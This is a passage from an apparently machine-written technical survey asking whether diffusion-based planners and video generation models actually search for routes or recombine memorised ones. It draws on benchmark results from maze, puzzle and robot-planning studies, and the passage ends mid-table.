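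In the small maze, the constraints "through B" and "through H" nearly meet the condition because they concern different steps. The block constraints "A above B" and "B above C" don't, because both restrict where B goes. The theory gives no reason to expect block orders to compose reliably, which makes it more plausible that the demonstrations already contained those orders.

Better sampling doesn't always fix failed compositions, although Du and colleagues attribute these failures to the sampler. In Bradley and colleagues' color experiments, yellow objects composed with blue ones but not with red ones, and more sophisticated samplers also failed on the pairs that didn't compose.

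The same idea applies to a single network that receives all its conditions at once. Bradley proves that such a network's distribution composes exactly when each part of its score depends only on that part and its own condition. In the object-placing experiment, a network that received a grid marking every object's location could place up to seven objects, while one that received the locations as a list never placed more than three, the most in its training data. Testing only one of these encodings would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

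### More constraints than in training

Yang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers*, trained a separate denoiser for each type of constraint, such as "these two objects don't overlap" or "this one is left of that one", so that each type could be learned once and reused. To arrange objects on a tray, a program adds the outputs of the relevant denoisers and uses the sum to correct the arrangement step by step. After training on problems with three to five objects, the solver packed six with a robot arm. Ten samples were enough to solve 60% to 80% of the hardest packing problems.

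A problem counts as solved here if any of several samples works, so the result depends partly on an outside check to identify the working sample. In the stacking and robot tasks, another program also chose the order in which to place the objects. Stacking five objects took an average of 33 calls to the solver. StructDiffusion, which uses one transformer for the whole scene, generalized better than the compositional approach when packing more triangles than in training.

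Puzzles separate the learned part from the search more cleanly. In *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (Oarga and Du, 2025), a network learns an energy function for a single chessboard row with one queen. The program adds up that energy over every row, column and diagonal to solve the N-queens puzzle, in which no queen may attack another. All the training rows come from one solved board.

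Ordinary reverse diffusion solved the four-queens puzzle in 12 of 100 attempts, only slightly better than the 8 or so expected from placing one queen at random in each row and column. Oarga and Du then ran eight candidates, called particles, in parallel. At each step, their program compared the particles' energies, tended to drop those with high energy and copy those with low energy, and added noise. This solved the puzzle in 99 of 100 attempts.

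They also tried 3-SAT, where the solver must set each variable to true or false so that at least one of the three parts of every clause is true. The network learned the energy of a single clause. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

| Particles | Eight queens | 3-SAT, 20 variables | 3-SAT, 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 30 | 2 |
| 64 | 34 | 70 | 7 |
| 128 | 87 | 78 | 18 |
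| 1,024 | 97 | 91 | 43 |

The training formulas had 10 to 20 variables, so only the last column measures extrapolation beyond the training sizes. The best competing neural solver reached 58 and 37 on the two sizes.

This system searches, and it solves more problems when it can keep more particles. But the researchers wrote the search procedure, and the network contributes a rule for scoring small pieces. Training on single clauses alone doesn't account for the result, because the 3-SAT score at the smaller size was 57 without further training on complete formulas and 91 with it.

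The solver may need many particles because of how the networks represent the constraints. In *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026) point out that adding unrestricted energies can leave false low points where a solver gets stuck. They use networks whose energy is convex, or bowl-shaped. The sum of these energies is also convex, so a solver can find the lowest point by moving downhill. They report that this matches or improves on the particle method.

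Minimizing a convex energy may produce a board with fractional queens. The four-queens puzzle has exactly two solutions, which share no squares, so their average places half a queen on each of eight squares. Under a convex energy, this average scores at least as well as the worse of the two solutions, so it can tie with them. Roketlishvili and colleagues add a small random tilt to break such ties, but they state that their guarantee covers only the continuous problem, not the final board.

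### An obstacle nobody recorded

A new obstacle is the hardest constraint in this group because it makes some stored routes wrong. Every recorded walk is still possible when a user asks for a route through B and H, but after someone puts a box in a corridor, the model still tends to generate walks through the box. The box has no training label either, so the user has to supply a penalty for touching it, which steers the sampler through guidance. *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2023) is an early example of this method for robot arms.

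*Function-Space Diffusion for Motion Planning* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer version, FSD-MP, in four environments with obstacles added after training. It compares FSD-MP with GPMP, an optimizer that follows cost gradients toward a smooth, collision-free path and does not learn from demonstrations. Each method produced 100 trajectories for each of 120 start-goal pairs. The table gives the share of trajectories without a collision.

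| Environment | FSD-MP, original obstacles, no cost gradient | FSD-MP, extra obstacles, with cost gradient | GPMP, extra obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, few obstacles | 99.9% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Point robot, many obstacles | 99.8% | 62.6% | 50.2% |
| Robot arm among spheres | 83.8% | 75.5% | 76.4% |
| Robot arm in a warehouse | 90.3% | 100% | 95.0% |

The first column shows how much the model had memorized. Its inputs don't describe the obstacles, so it must have learned their positions from the demonstrations, and it avoided them almost perfectly in the crowded environment, where GPMP scored only 58.3%. When extra obstacles were added there, the model's advantage over GPMP shrank from 41 points to 12, even with guidance from the cost gradient.

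Averaged over the four environments with extra obstacles, FSD-MP produced 84% valid trajectories and GPMP 80%. By this comparison, the cost gradient can produce most of the success without any learned model. The learned model adds 12 percentage points in the crowded environment, 5 in the warehouse and nothing in the other two. These differences are only a rough estimate of its contribution, because GPMP is a different algorithm, not FSD-MP with its network removed. The learned model matters more for finely divided paths. With 1,024 points per path instead of 64, GPMP found at least one valid trajectory for only 35.8% of pairs in the crowded environment, while FSD-MP stayed at 91.7%.

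There is no test of FSD-MP with extra obstacles and no cost gradient, so we can't tell how many of its ordinary routes would have missed the new obstacles by chance. This matters most for the success rate, because a pair counts as solved if any of its 100 trajectories is valid. If each unguided trajectory had an independent 5% chance of avoiding the obstacles, at least one of the 100 would be valid 99.4% of the time. A high success rate could then come from the collision checker filtering stored routes. In the warehouse, the share of valid trajectories rose when obstacles were added, presumably because the cost gradient also corrected collisions with the old ones.

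The choice of cost function also matters. *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that guidance by one type of cost doesn't generalize well enough, and adds several types together. If a planner generalizes better after an engineer writes more costs, the improvement is partly due to the engineer's work.

A network can also learn how obstacles constrain a trajectory. *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (2024) describes a planner that takes the obstacles' positions as input and learns an energy function for trajectories among six obstacles. For a more crowded maze, a program splits the obstacles into groups and adds the energies for each group. When the number of obstacles doubled, the success rate stayed close to its original level, while other learned planners got much worse. Because the network learned to avoid obstacles in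 training, this result is better evidence for the learned model than a test with a handwritten cost function.

Avoiding randomly placed obstacles still isn't evidence that the model compares routes, because a small sideways shift is often enough to get past them. A stricter test would leave only a distant detour, as in the locked-door case, and would use only start-goal pairs for which the unguided sampler never produces a valid route in, say, a thousand attempts.

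## Planners that are given a search procedure

Claims that a plain sampler such as Diffuser performs search are inferences from its results. Other planners add a search procedure around the diffusion model, explicit in the code. Their results show what search adds to a sampler and which new goals the sampler still can't reach even with search.

### A tree of half-finished plans

Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used together with its networks, builds a tree of possible choices and spends most of its trials on branches that have scored well so far. It doesn't suit a maze well, because a route of 500 steps would need a tree 500 levels deep, and an agent that can push itself in any direction has infinitely many branches at each level. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) made the tree manageable by changing what its nodes and branches stand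 for.

In one experiment, a plan of 500 states consists of five subplans. The denoiser, which comes from *Diffusion Forcing*, can hold different parts of a plan at different noise levels, so it can denoise the first subplan while the later ones are still mostly noise. Each node of the search tree is a plan denoised up to a certain subplan.

Each branch sets a strength of guidance for the next subplan. Guidance pulls every state of the plan straight toward the goal, regardless of walls. Without it, the denoiser generates plans that resemble the recordings and may lead anywhere, while strong guidance produces plans that head for the goal but may end up against a wall. In the medium and large mazes, each node has five branches, with guidance levels of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

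The program works in rounds of four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the root, it moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of V + β√(ln N / n). V is the child's average score so far, n is the number of visits to the child, and N is the number of visits to its parent.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a node with an untried guidance level, the denoiser generates the next subplan at that level.
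3. Simulation: the denoiser roughly completes the rest of the plan by skipping most of the denoising steps. A handwritten function then scores the whole plan. It penalizes impossible jumps between positions and gives (H − t)/H points for reaching the goal at step t of H.
4. Backpropagation: the program adds this score to the records of the new node and every node above it.

The formula in the first step balances high-scoring branches against rarely visited ones. Suppose a parent has had ten visits, β is 0.5, and one child averaged 0.5 over eight visits while the other averaged 0.3 over two. The formula gives 0.77 for the first child and 0.84 for the second, so the second gets the next visit. If that visit also scores 0.3, the program goes back to the first child.

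The program stops when a plan reaches the goal or after 500 rounds. It produces alternatives, compares them against the goal and abandons poor ones, so it clearly searches. It can also find a detour, because an unguided branch that at first leads away from the goal still gets a high score if its rough completion reaches the goal.

### What the tree adds

Yoon and colleagues tested the planner on OGBench mazes with a point robot and a simulated ant. One baseline drew many plans from Diffuser and kept the best, using about as many denoising steps as the tree search. The table gives success rates.

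| Maze | Diffuser, one plan | Diffuser, best of many | Diffuser with inpainting | Diffusion Forcing | Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 58% | 60% | 84% | 65% | 100% |
| Point, large | 44% | 34% | 94% | 74% | 98% |
| Point, giant | 0% | 4% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Ant, medium | 36% | 48% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Ant, large | 14% | 20% | 86% | 57% | 98% |
| Ant, giant | 0% | 4% | 12% | 24% | 94% |

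Sampling more plans from Diffuser hardly helped. But the first two columns understate Diffuser's performance, because the researchers replaced its usual inpainting with the guidance toward the goal that the tree search uses. With inpainting, a single plan performs nearly as well as the tree search in the medium ant maze and the large point maze. The gap is hard to explain without search only in the giant mazes.

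Diffuser and the tree search also use different networks, so a comparison on the same denoiser is more informative. In a separate experiment by Yoon and colleagues on the giant point maze, the denoiser scored 34% alone and 100% with tree search. Without the schedule that denoises earlier subplans first, the tree search scored only 18%. The search apparently needs to fix the beginning of a route before it can evaluate continuations.

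A greedy tree, which picks the best candidate at every branching point and never goes back, solved none of the tasks in the giant point maze with either five or twenty children per node. It compared many alternatives but couldn't undo an early choice that turned out badly.

For a robot arm with several cubes, the branches also specify which cube to move. With the same low-level controller and regular replanning, the tree search succeeded on 50% of two-cube tasks and Diffuser on 12%. With three cubes, the figures were 6% and 4%. With a controller trained only on single-cube data, the tree search succeeded on 78% of tasks with two cubes, 40% with three and 24% with four. Here the search chooses the order of the blocks, which something outside the sampler apparently chose in Diffuser's stacking tests. The engineers still supplied a lot, including the rule that only one cube moves at a time and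 a score of zero for plans that leave a cube in midair.

### The price of a tree, and a faster one

If each node has five branches and the goal lies five subplans away, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of guidance levels. At ten subplans there are almost 10 million. The search visits only a small share of them, but search time still grows quickly with distance to the goal. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reduced this time by running many rounds at once on the same snapshot of the tree and by training the denoiser on trajectories that keep only one of every few states.

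| Planner | Large point maze | Giant point maze |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, one plan | 44% in 6.5 s | 0% in 6.4 s |
| Tree search | 98% in 175 s | 100% in 264 s |
| Tree search, parallel rounds only | 100% in 7.0 s | 100% in 9.8 s |
| Tree search, both changes | 80% in 4.1 s | 100% in 2.4 s |

Parallel rounds save time only if they explore different branches. The program therefore counts the branches that other rounds in the batch have already chosen and steers new rounds elsewhere. Without this count, planning in the giant point maze took 221 seconds instead of about 13. Running more than 200 rounds at once lowered success because the choices relied on outdated scores. Success was lower in the large maze because the shortened trajectories leave too little training data about starting positions.

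The fast version compares many plans in less time than Diffuser takes to produce one, so someone who timed both planners would probably be wrong about which one searches.

### Joining short recordings

The mazes in these tests were less new to the planners than they may seem, because a single training recording may often have passed through both the start and the goal. Each recording lasted 1,000 steps, or 2,000 in the giant maze, twice as long as the plans.

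OGBench's stitching datasets are a stricter test, since each recording covers at most four cells. On these, the tree search with replanning solved 90% of tasks in the medium point maze, compared with 76% for Diffuser with replanning. In the large maze, the tree search solved 20% and Diffuser solved 34%. The test has five start-goal pairs per maze, and the 20% didn't vary between random seeds, so the tree search probably solved the same pair every time. Yoon and colleagues attribute the low score to the short recordings, which limited how deep it could search.

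CompDiffuser, which composed about as well as Eq-Net on manipulation tasks, needs only short recordings. During training, a program cuts each recording into overlapping chunks and adds noise to them. The network learns to denoise one chunk while seeing the noisy edges of its neighbors. For a long route, the program lines up K chunks of pure noise and gives the start to the first and the goal to the last. The plan's probability is then proportional to

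p(τ₁ | start, τ₂) · p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) · … · p(τ_K | τ_{K−1}, goal)

Each factor involves only a chunk and its neighbors, so a plan can be likely even if no recording resembles it as a whole. At every denoising step, the program can update all the chunks in parallel, or one after another so that each update uses the newest version of the previous chunk. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* uses sequential updates for its main results. In the giant point maze, without replanning, parallel updates succeeded 45% of the time and sequential ones 53%.

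State-Covering Trajectory Stitching (SCoTS) joins the recordings before the planner trains. It first learns a map of states in which distance approximates the number of steps between them. It then takes a recorded segment, picks a random direction on the map, and looks for other segments that begin near where this one ends. Each candidate gets the score

progress in the chosen direction + β · distance from places already visited

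The program attaches the best candidate, smooths the join with a small diffusion model, and repeats. The planner tested was a hierarchical version of Diffuser, trained on the resulting long trajectories. It generates widely spaced waypoints and then fills in the steps between them.

The next table compares these methods on the stitching datasets. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* reports the figures for the hierarchical planner before and after augmentation.

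| Maze | Tree search with replanning | Hierarchical planner | Same planner after SCoTS | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 90% | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| Point, large | 20% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Point, giant | – | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Ant, medium | – | 71% | 97% | 96% |
| Ant, large | – | 36% | 93% | 86% |
| Ant, giant | – | 0% | 87% | 65% |

SCoTS raised the same planner from 0% to 100% in the giant point maze without adding any search when the planner runs. It compares alternatives while building the training data, but ranks them using a random direction and novelty because no goal exists yet. The planner learns from this data, so it doesn't have to repeat the comparisons when it runs. On noisier recordings of the ant in the large maze, the planner rose from 13% to 98%, while CompDiffuser reached 27%.

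In the large point maze, the one method that searches at test time did far worse than the two that don't. Anyone who treated success on these unseen pairs as evidence of search would have wrongly judged it the least likely of the three to search. The experiments differ in some details, including the controllers, but these differences are unlikely to explain an 80-point gap.

### Is CompDiffuser searching?

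CompDiffuser keeps one version of each chunk at a time. It does not score routes and has no way to reject one. Information from the goal can spread through all the chunks, and a chunk can change when its neighbor does, but the same is true of Diffuser's columns and the five averaged points. CompDiffuser therefore seems best described as local recombination with larger pieces.

Replanning raised the planner's success with the ant in the giant maze from 27% to 65%. The program replans when the ant strays too far from its current plan, and it doesn't compare the new plan with the old one. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from recovering after poor execution rather than from discarding bad plans.

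The number of chunks is another sign, because an engineer has to choose it in advance, as with the length of Diffuser's plans, and the best choice depends on the task. In the giant point maze, the success rate without replanning stayed between 50% and 56% with 7 to 12 chunks. When there were more chunks than the route needed, parts of the plan went back and forth to use up the extra length. A search that compared routes by length would drop such a detour. The paper suggests drawing several candidate plans and rejecting the bad ones, which would add a simple search.

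### Diffusion as a supplier of next steps

Two planners from October 2026 more cleanly separate generating routes from choosing among them. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) use diffusion only to generate states a short way ahead. Their system, ID-WM, denoises without adding fresh noise, so the same initial set of random numbers always produces the same nearby state. Choosing those numbers therefore determines where to go next.

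The program draws 300 sequences of five such picks, and the diffusion model turns each sequence into five waypoints, each at most 25 steps from the one before. The program ranks the sequences by how close their final waypoints are to the goal, keeps the best 30, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats. A second search of the same kind finds the actions that lead from one waypoint to the next, using a network that predicts the effect of each action.

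ID-WM succeeded 77% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block to a random position. A single-level planner, which searches directly over actions, succeeded 21% of the time, as did a model trained to imitate the recordings. ID-WM can also find different solutions to the same task, such as turning the block clockwise in one plan and counterclockwise in another.

The search sometimes exploits the model's mistakes. Unusual random numbers can make the diffusion model produce impossible jumps, which score well if they land near the goal. Zhou and colleagues penalized such numbers, which consistently raised the success rate.

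A search can also return long routes, so long routes are weak evidence against search. In the medium maze, ID-WM's successful routes took an average of 164 steps, while those of a reinforcement-learning method with learned values took 34. ID-WM ranks routes only by the distance between the last waypoint and the goal, so a roundabout route scores as well as a direct one.

### A planner with nothing to retrieve

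If a planner has no training data, its success can't come from recall. Fatemi, Liang and Fioretto (2026), in *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores*, replace the learned denoiser with formulas. Their planner moves groups of robots across a flat map. At each denoising step, every point of a path gets a push away from obstacles and other robots, a push to respect the speed limit, and a push to reduce

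Σ ‖x_{h+1} − 2x_h + x_{h−1}‖²

where x_h is the robot's position at step h. This sum is zero when every point lies halfway between its neighbors, which is also where the repeated averaging of five points ends up. All the pushes are local, and the formulas contain nothing about which routes are common.

The planner solved 96% to 100% of scenes on four kinds of map with up to 18 robots. On a larger map, it planned for 300 robots among 100 obstacles in about five seconds. This looks like proof that local denoising can plan a route without any memory. But the planner starts from a rough route that another program has already found, often with a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which grows collision-free branches outward until they connect the start and the goal. Fatemi and colleagues also tried starting from a straight line:

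| Map | 6 robots, straight line | 6 robots, RRT | 18 robots, straight line | 18 robots, RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 98% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Many obstacles | 92% | 99% | 68% | 92% |
| Rooms | 7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Shelves | 16% | 100% | 0% | 99% |

Local refinement is enough to get around scattered obstacles, but when long walls stand in the way, nearly all of the success depends on the earlier search. The low success rates somewhat overstate the failure, because a scene counts as solved only if every robot succeeds. If the robots succeed independently, solving 7% of scenes with six robots means that about 64% of individual robots succeed, and many of those robots may have had a nearly clear path.

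Fatemi and colleagues found that removing the random noise left success on these maps the same or slightly higher, so the refinement works much like an ordinary trajectory optimizer. Noise seemed to help only when 8 or 12 robots had to pass through a single narrow opening.

These results show that a planner can have no stored routes and reach unseen goals almost every time, even though a separate search chooses its route. They don't show that Diffuser would fail in the same rooms, because Diffuser's network has learned from recordings what corridors look like, and Diffuser starts from pure noise, which leaves the overall shape of the route open for longer.

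### Plotting success against computation

These cases suggest a test for systems whose workings are hidden. The test measures how the success rate changes as the model gets more computation at inference, with the model and the unseen goals held fixed. Extra computation should help a search as long as it has promising alternatives left to try, but it doesn't help a lookup table. Both visible searches improve as expected. In the giant point maze, Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion's success rate rises to nearly 100% as its budget of denoising steps grows, and ID-WM succeeds more often when it samples more sequences.

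Other cases fit less well. The last row of this table comes from Clark and Shkurti's experiments with a network that only copied its recordings.

| Planner | Does it search? | Extra computation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree, giant point maze | Yes | 20 children per node instead of 5 | 0% → 0% |
| Single-level planner, T-shaped block | Yes | 45 replans instead of 15 | 21% → 28% |
| U-Net, corner-to-corner maze | No | 50 denoising steps instead of 10 | 84% → 100% |

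By this measure, the copying network appears to search more than the two planners that actually do, but its extra steps removed small errors from routes it already had. The greedy tree stayed at zero because it never went back to an earlier choice. The single-level planner gained little because its predictions became less accurate with every step, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that more search wouldn't have fixed this. A system that searches can therefore still produce a flat curve if its search method is poor or its model is faulty.

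If a checker can recognize a correct answer, drawing more samples raises the success rate, as it did for the transformers that could abort and retry. This increase doesn't show whether the sampler itself plans. The same is true when someone generates many clips with a video model and keeps the best one. Success can also level off with resampling. For example, it stops at 50% if the sampler solves half of the goals easily and can never solve the rest.

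A better version of the test compares the system's success rate at each number of attempts with that of independent samples from the same model. Suppose a route needs the right guidance level in each of five subplans, with five levels to choose from and only one combination that works. Independent samples find it once in 3,125 attempts on average, so 500 of them succeed about 15% of the time. A tree search that got a reliable score after every choice would need at most 25 attempts. A system that improves much faster than resampling must be using what it learned from earlier attempts, which copying and one-pass recombination don't do. The published comparison for Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion is close to this, but its independent samples came from Diffuser rather than from the tree's own denoiser.

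To test whether a network searches internally, a tester would have to give it more internal steps while allowing only one sample and no outside checker. The tasks should be ones that polishing the output can't solve, such as mazes where the only route is a long detour. Many networks can't be tested this way. The path-finding transformers make one pass through a fixed number of layers for each node they write, so the only way to give them more computation is to let them try again.

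## Video models asked to solve mazes

A diffusion-based video model produces a clip over many denoising steps, and researchers can decode the unfinished clip after each one. If the model tried different routes through a maze during denoising, the decoded clips might show the route changing between steps.

A tester gives the model a written instruction and a picture showing the maze's walls, start and goal. The picture becomes the first frame of the video. In Frozen Lake, a simple grid game, an elf starts in the top left corner and has to reach a gift without stepping on a frozen lake. The tester asks for an animation of the elf walking to the gift, with a still camera and no changes to the layout. The model generates the remaining frames, and the elf's movement across those frames is the plan.

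Only the first frame is fixed, so unlike Diffuser's plans, the clip doesn't automatically end at the goal. But the model also redraws the maze in every frame, so it could move the gift or remove a lake.

### Scores that depend on the checker

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) drew attention to the subject by reporting that Google's Veo 3 could solve visual problems, including mazes, without special training. The paper compares the video's frames to the reasoning steps a language model writes out and calls them a "chain of frames". The comparison is loose, because most video diffusion models denoise all the frames together instead of finishing one before starting the next.

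Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning via Video*, tested video models on five types of maze. They measured how often the moving figure reached the goal, how often it followed the shortest valid route exactly, and how much longer its successful routes were than the shortest one. These are the results for regular mazes:

| Model | Reached the goal | Followed the shortest route | Extra length |
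|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 75.0% | 1.4% | 303% |
| Veo 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 0% | 141% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 6.9% | 0% | 389% |
| Wan2.2-5B, fine-tuned on mazes | 76.4% | 33.3% | 10% |

Sora 2's successful routes were on average about four times as long as necessary. The first measure is too generous because a figure that walks through walls can still reach the goal. The second can be too strict because some mazes have several valid routes.

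The choice of measure also affects what seems to transfer to new mazes. After fine-tuning on regular mazes, the model reached the goal in 69.4% of three-dimensional mazes, up from 31.9%, but never followed the shortest route. In this case, the model may mainly have learned to finish at the goal, although Wan and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models as having transferable reasoning abilities.

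*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter check. A program examined every frame for wall crossings and changes to the maze, and Veo 3 passed in only 3.67% of cases. When a vision-language model judged the clips instead, Veo 3 scored between 39% and 52%, depending on the kind of maze. The vision-language model often missed violations that lasted only a frame or so. The paper is inconsistent about which method produced the 3.67% headline score, but that figure is far outside the vision-language model's range, so it must come from the program.

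The judge also checked for visible exploration, such as turning back from a dead end. This appeared in at most 2.5% of Veo 3's clips but in 40% to 78% of Sora 2's. Hesitation at junctions is some evidence of search in rats, but it is weaker evidence in Sora 2, which altered the maze in about half of its clips and produced none that passed the program's check. Cai and colleagues conclude from Veo 3's direct routes that it matches patterns instead of searching. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that denoises all its frames together could settle on a route without showing the ones it rejected.

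Newer models still score low on mazes. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report scores of 26.0% for Veo 3.1, 23.5% for Kling V3 and 3.1% for Sora 2. Their mazes and scoring rules differ from those of the earlier tests, so the scores don't measure progress from 2025 to 2026. Sora 2 scored 75%, 0% and 3% in the three studies.

### A route that settles by the fifth step

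In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) examined the generation process of two open-weight models, Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5, on more than 480 mazes. Most of their results concern Wan2.2, which takes 40 denoising steps to make a five-second clip.

Both models use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that mixes a clip x₀ and noise ε in simpler proportions, with a noise level t between 0 and 1:

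x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network learns to predict v = ε − x₀. At any step, a program can therefore estimate the finished clip as

x̂₀ = x_t − t · v

If the prediction is exact, the noise cancels and the estimate equals x₀. Early in the process, the estimate is blurry but often shows where the elf will go.

To compare an early estimate with the final clip, Newman and colleagues counted how many pixels changed in each grid cell over the full length of both. This gives two lists with one number per cell, and the numbers are high along the elf's route. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if the motion is distributed in the same way and 0 if it occurs in entirely different cells.

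In 4 × 4 mazes, the similarity already averaged 93% after step 5 of 40 and was nearly perfect after step 10. For comparison, if two six-cell routes had the same amount of motion in every cell and differed in one cell, their similarity would be 5/6, or 83%. An average of 93% means that most early routes were very close to the final one, although a few may have changed a lot. In larger mazes, step 10 or 15 was a better time to judge which clips would succeed, which suggests that the route settles somewhat later.

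The seed, the random numbers that denoising starts from, strongly influenced the route. On the researchers' measure of diversity, routes from different seeds differed by 68%. The researchers also took partly denoised clips, added noise back and let the model finish them again. The new routes differed by at most 25%, even when they added the noise after the first step.

### Picking promising clips

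If the route is visible by step 5, finishing every clip wastes computation. With a budget of 400 denoising steps, a program can produce ten complete clips, or it can start 73 clips, look at each after five steps, and finish only the best one. Newman and colleagues ranked the unfinished clips by

score = 1 − d(end, goal) / d(start, goal) − 0.5 · λ

where d is the distance in rows plus columns and λ is the share of frames in which the elf is on an obstacle. The checker has to know the positions of the elf, the gift and all the lakes, though not the solution.

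The formula is crude. A clip in which the elf reaches the gift but spends a fifth of the time on lakes scores 0.9, while a legal route that covers two-thirds of the distance scores 0.67. It still worked well in 8 × 8 mazes, where randomly chosen clips succeeded 3.9% of the time and the checker's top two picks succeeded 21.4% of the time. Much of the success after selection therefore depends on a program that detects whether the elf is on a lake.

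### Long routes and tempting shortcuts

Even with selection, Wan2.2 reliably solved only mazes that needed no more than about nine moves. Its success rate fell sharply between 10 and 12 moves and was below 10% from 13 moves on. The next table gives success rates with selection. Its second column gives the minimum number of moves between opposite corners, and its last two columns give correlations with success.

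| Grid | Fewest moves to the far corner | Goal in the far corner | Goal placed at random | Path length | Share of lakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 6 | 100% | 97.2% | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 6 × 6 | 10 | 27.5% | 84.2% | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| 8 × 8 | 14 | 7.5% | 62.2% | −0.81 | −0.05 |
| 10 × 10 | 18 | 0% | 41.2% | −0.79 | 0.05 |

The model's success rate is higher in the middle columns, where the goal is placed at random. A randomly placed goal is usually closer to the start than the far corner is, and Newman and colleagues attribute the whole difference to path length. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that the model copes well with varied goals. A test of that would have to vary the goal's position while keeping the route equally long.

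The researchers suspect that the clip is too short. It has 81 frames, so a route of 14 moves leaves the elf fewer than six frames per cell. If so, the limit reflects the elf's walking speed rather than how far ahead the model can plan. But unfinished legal routes also made up most of Wan2.2's few failures in 4 × 4 mazes, where the routes are short, so lack of time is probably not the whole explanation.

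The lack of a correlation with lakes says little about search either. When there are few lakes, almost any direct route works, and when there are many, the elf may have only one corridor to follow. A model that continues locally from cell to cell could handle both. A small set of specially designed mazes is more informative:

| Maze | Moves needed | Clips that succeeded | Mazes solved with selection |
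|---|---|---|---|
| Gift right next to the elf | 1–2 | 60% | 100% |
| Narrow corridor between lakes | 3–7 | 69% | 100% |
| Decoy: a lake blocks the direct way to a nearby gift | 4–5 | 6% | 25% |
| Detour around a wall of lakes, small grid | 8 | 29% | 100% |
| Detour around a wall of lakes, larger grid | 12 | 0% | 0% |

The decoy mazes are similar to the locked-door test. The correct route is short enough for the clip, but the most obvious one is illegal because it crosses a lake. A model that compared both routes and checked them for lakes should choose the longer one, but the elf took it in only 6% of clips. In most of the others, the elf walked onto the lake. When clips of the small detour mazes failed, it was usually because the gift slid toward the elf.

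Newman and colleagues attribute the decoy failures to perception, saying that the sight of the nearby gift overwhelms the model. Another possible cause is that people in ordinary videos tend to walk straight toward things they want. There were only four decoy mazes, so the exact rate is uncertain. But the contrast with corridors of similar length is large, and it is better evidence against search than the path-length limit is.

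### Chaining short clips

To get past the limit, the researchers linked up to three clips. A program picked the clip in which the elf had made legal progress and ended up closest to the gift, and the last frame of that clip became the first frame of the next.

On routes of 10 to 13 moves, choosing from ten complete clips gave a success rate of 7.3%. Selecting by early estimates raised this to 16.4%, and adding chaining raised it to 67.3%. The method with chaining used up to three times as much computation as the other two. For routes of 14 moves or more, chaining raised success from 2.4% to 14.6%.

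Most of the improvement comes from chaining, which fits the view that Wan2.2 can produce short routes but has trouble fitting long ones into a single clip. Newman and colleagues conclude that video models have deeper reasoning abilities than standard tests reveal. The results show that the model's samples include useful short routes, but the program around the model again does the searching. Like the greedy tree, that program never returns to an earlier choice, and it stops if no clip gets closer to the gift. It could therefore fail on a maze where the elf first has to walk far away from the gift.

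### What early commitment rules out

The route usually doesn't change after step 5 of 40, even when the elf is heading for a lake. This is evidence that the model doesn't use its steps to try out routes and replace bad ones, because the route would then often change after step 5.

The model could still search during the first few steps. Each step sends the whole clip through a network with many layers, which might compare several routes before the first estimate becomes clear. The decoded estimates can't show whether this happens. At high noise, a denoiser's best estimate is an average, so it might show faint traces of several routes even if the network never compares them. If the network does compare routes, the estimate might still show only the chosen one.

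Wan2.2 also produced very different routes from different seeds, and in large mazes nearly all of them failed. A competent search should find a valid route from most seeds, although the routes might differ. Wan2.2's behavior looks more like that of a conditional sampler that draws a rough route early and then fills in the details. However, a poor search that stops after considering one or two routes would be hard to distinguish from such a sampler.

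### Generating the solution in order

Training can greatly raise these scores. In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a smaller version of Wan2.2 on videos of correct solutions, and every version they trained solved more than 98% of ordinary mazes. The low scores of models without this training therefore don't reflect a limit on what this kind of network can learn.

The more interesting results come from puzzles in which each move changes the situation. In Sokoban, a figure pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In FlowFree, the player fills a grid with paths that connect dots of the same color. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of generating solutions. Joint generation denoises a whole clip of fixed length at once. Causal generation finishes one segment before starting the next, so each new state can depend on all previous ones. Causal generation also lets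 the model end the clip with a red-bordered frame when the model has finished.

The score counts a solution only if every move is legal. In Sokoban, joint generation put all the boxes on their targets by the end 98.2% of the time, but only 50.8% of the clips followed the rules throughout. In the others, boxes vanished or objects jumped across the board. Causal generation with short segments reached the final state less often, 83.5% of the time, but nearly all of those clips were legal, so checking only the last frame would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

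The researchers then tested larger puzzles than any in training, as well as new arrangements of a simulated robot's workspace:

| Test | Joint | Causal, 32 frames at a time | Causal, 4 frames at a time | Causal, after corrective tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 boxes (at most 3 in training) | 0% | 23% | 51% | 74% |
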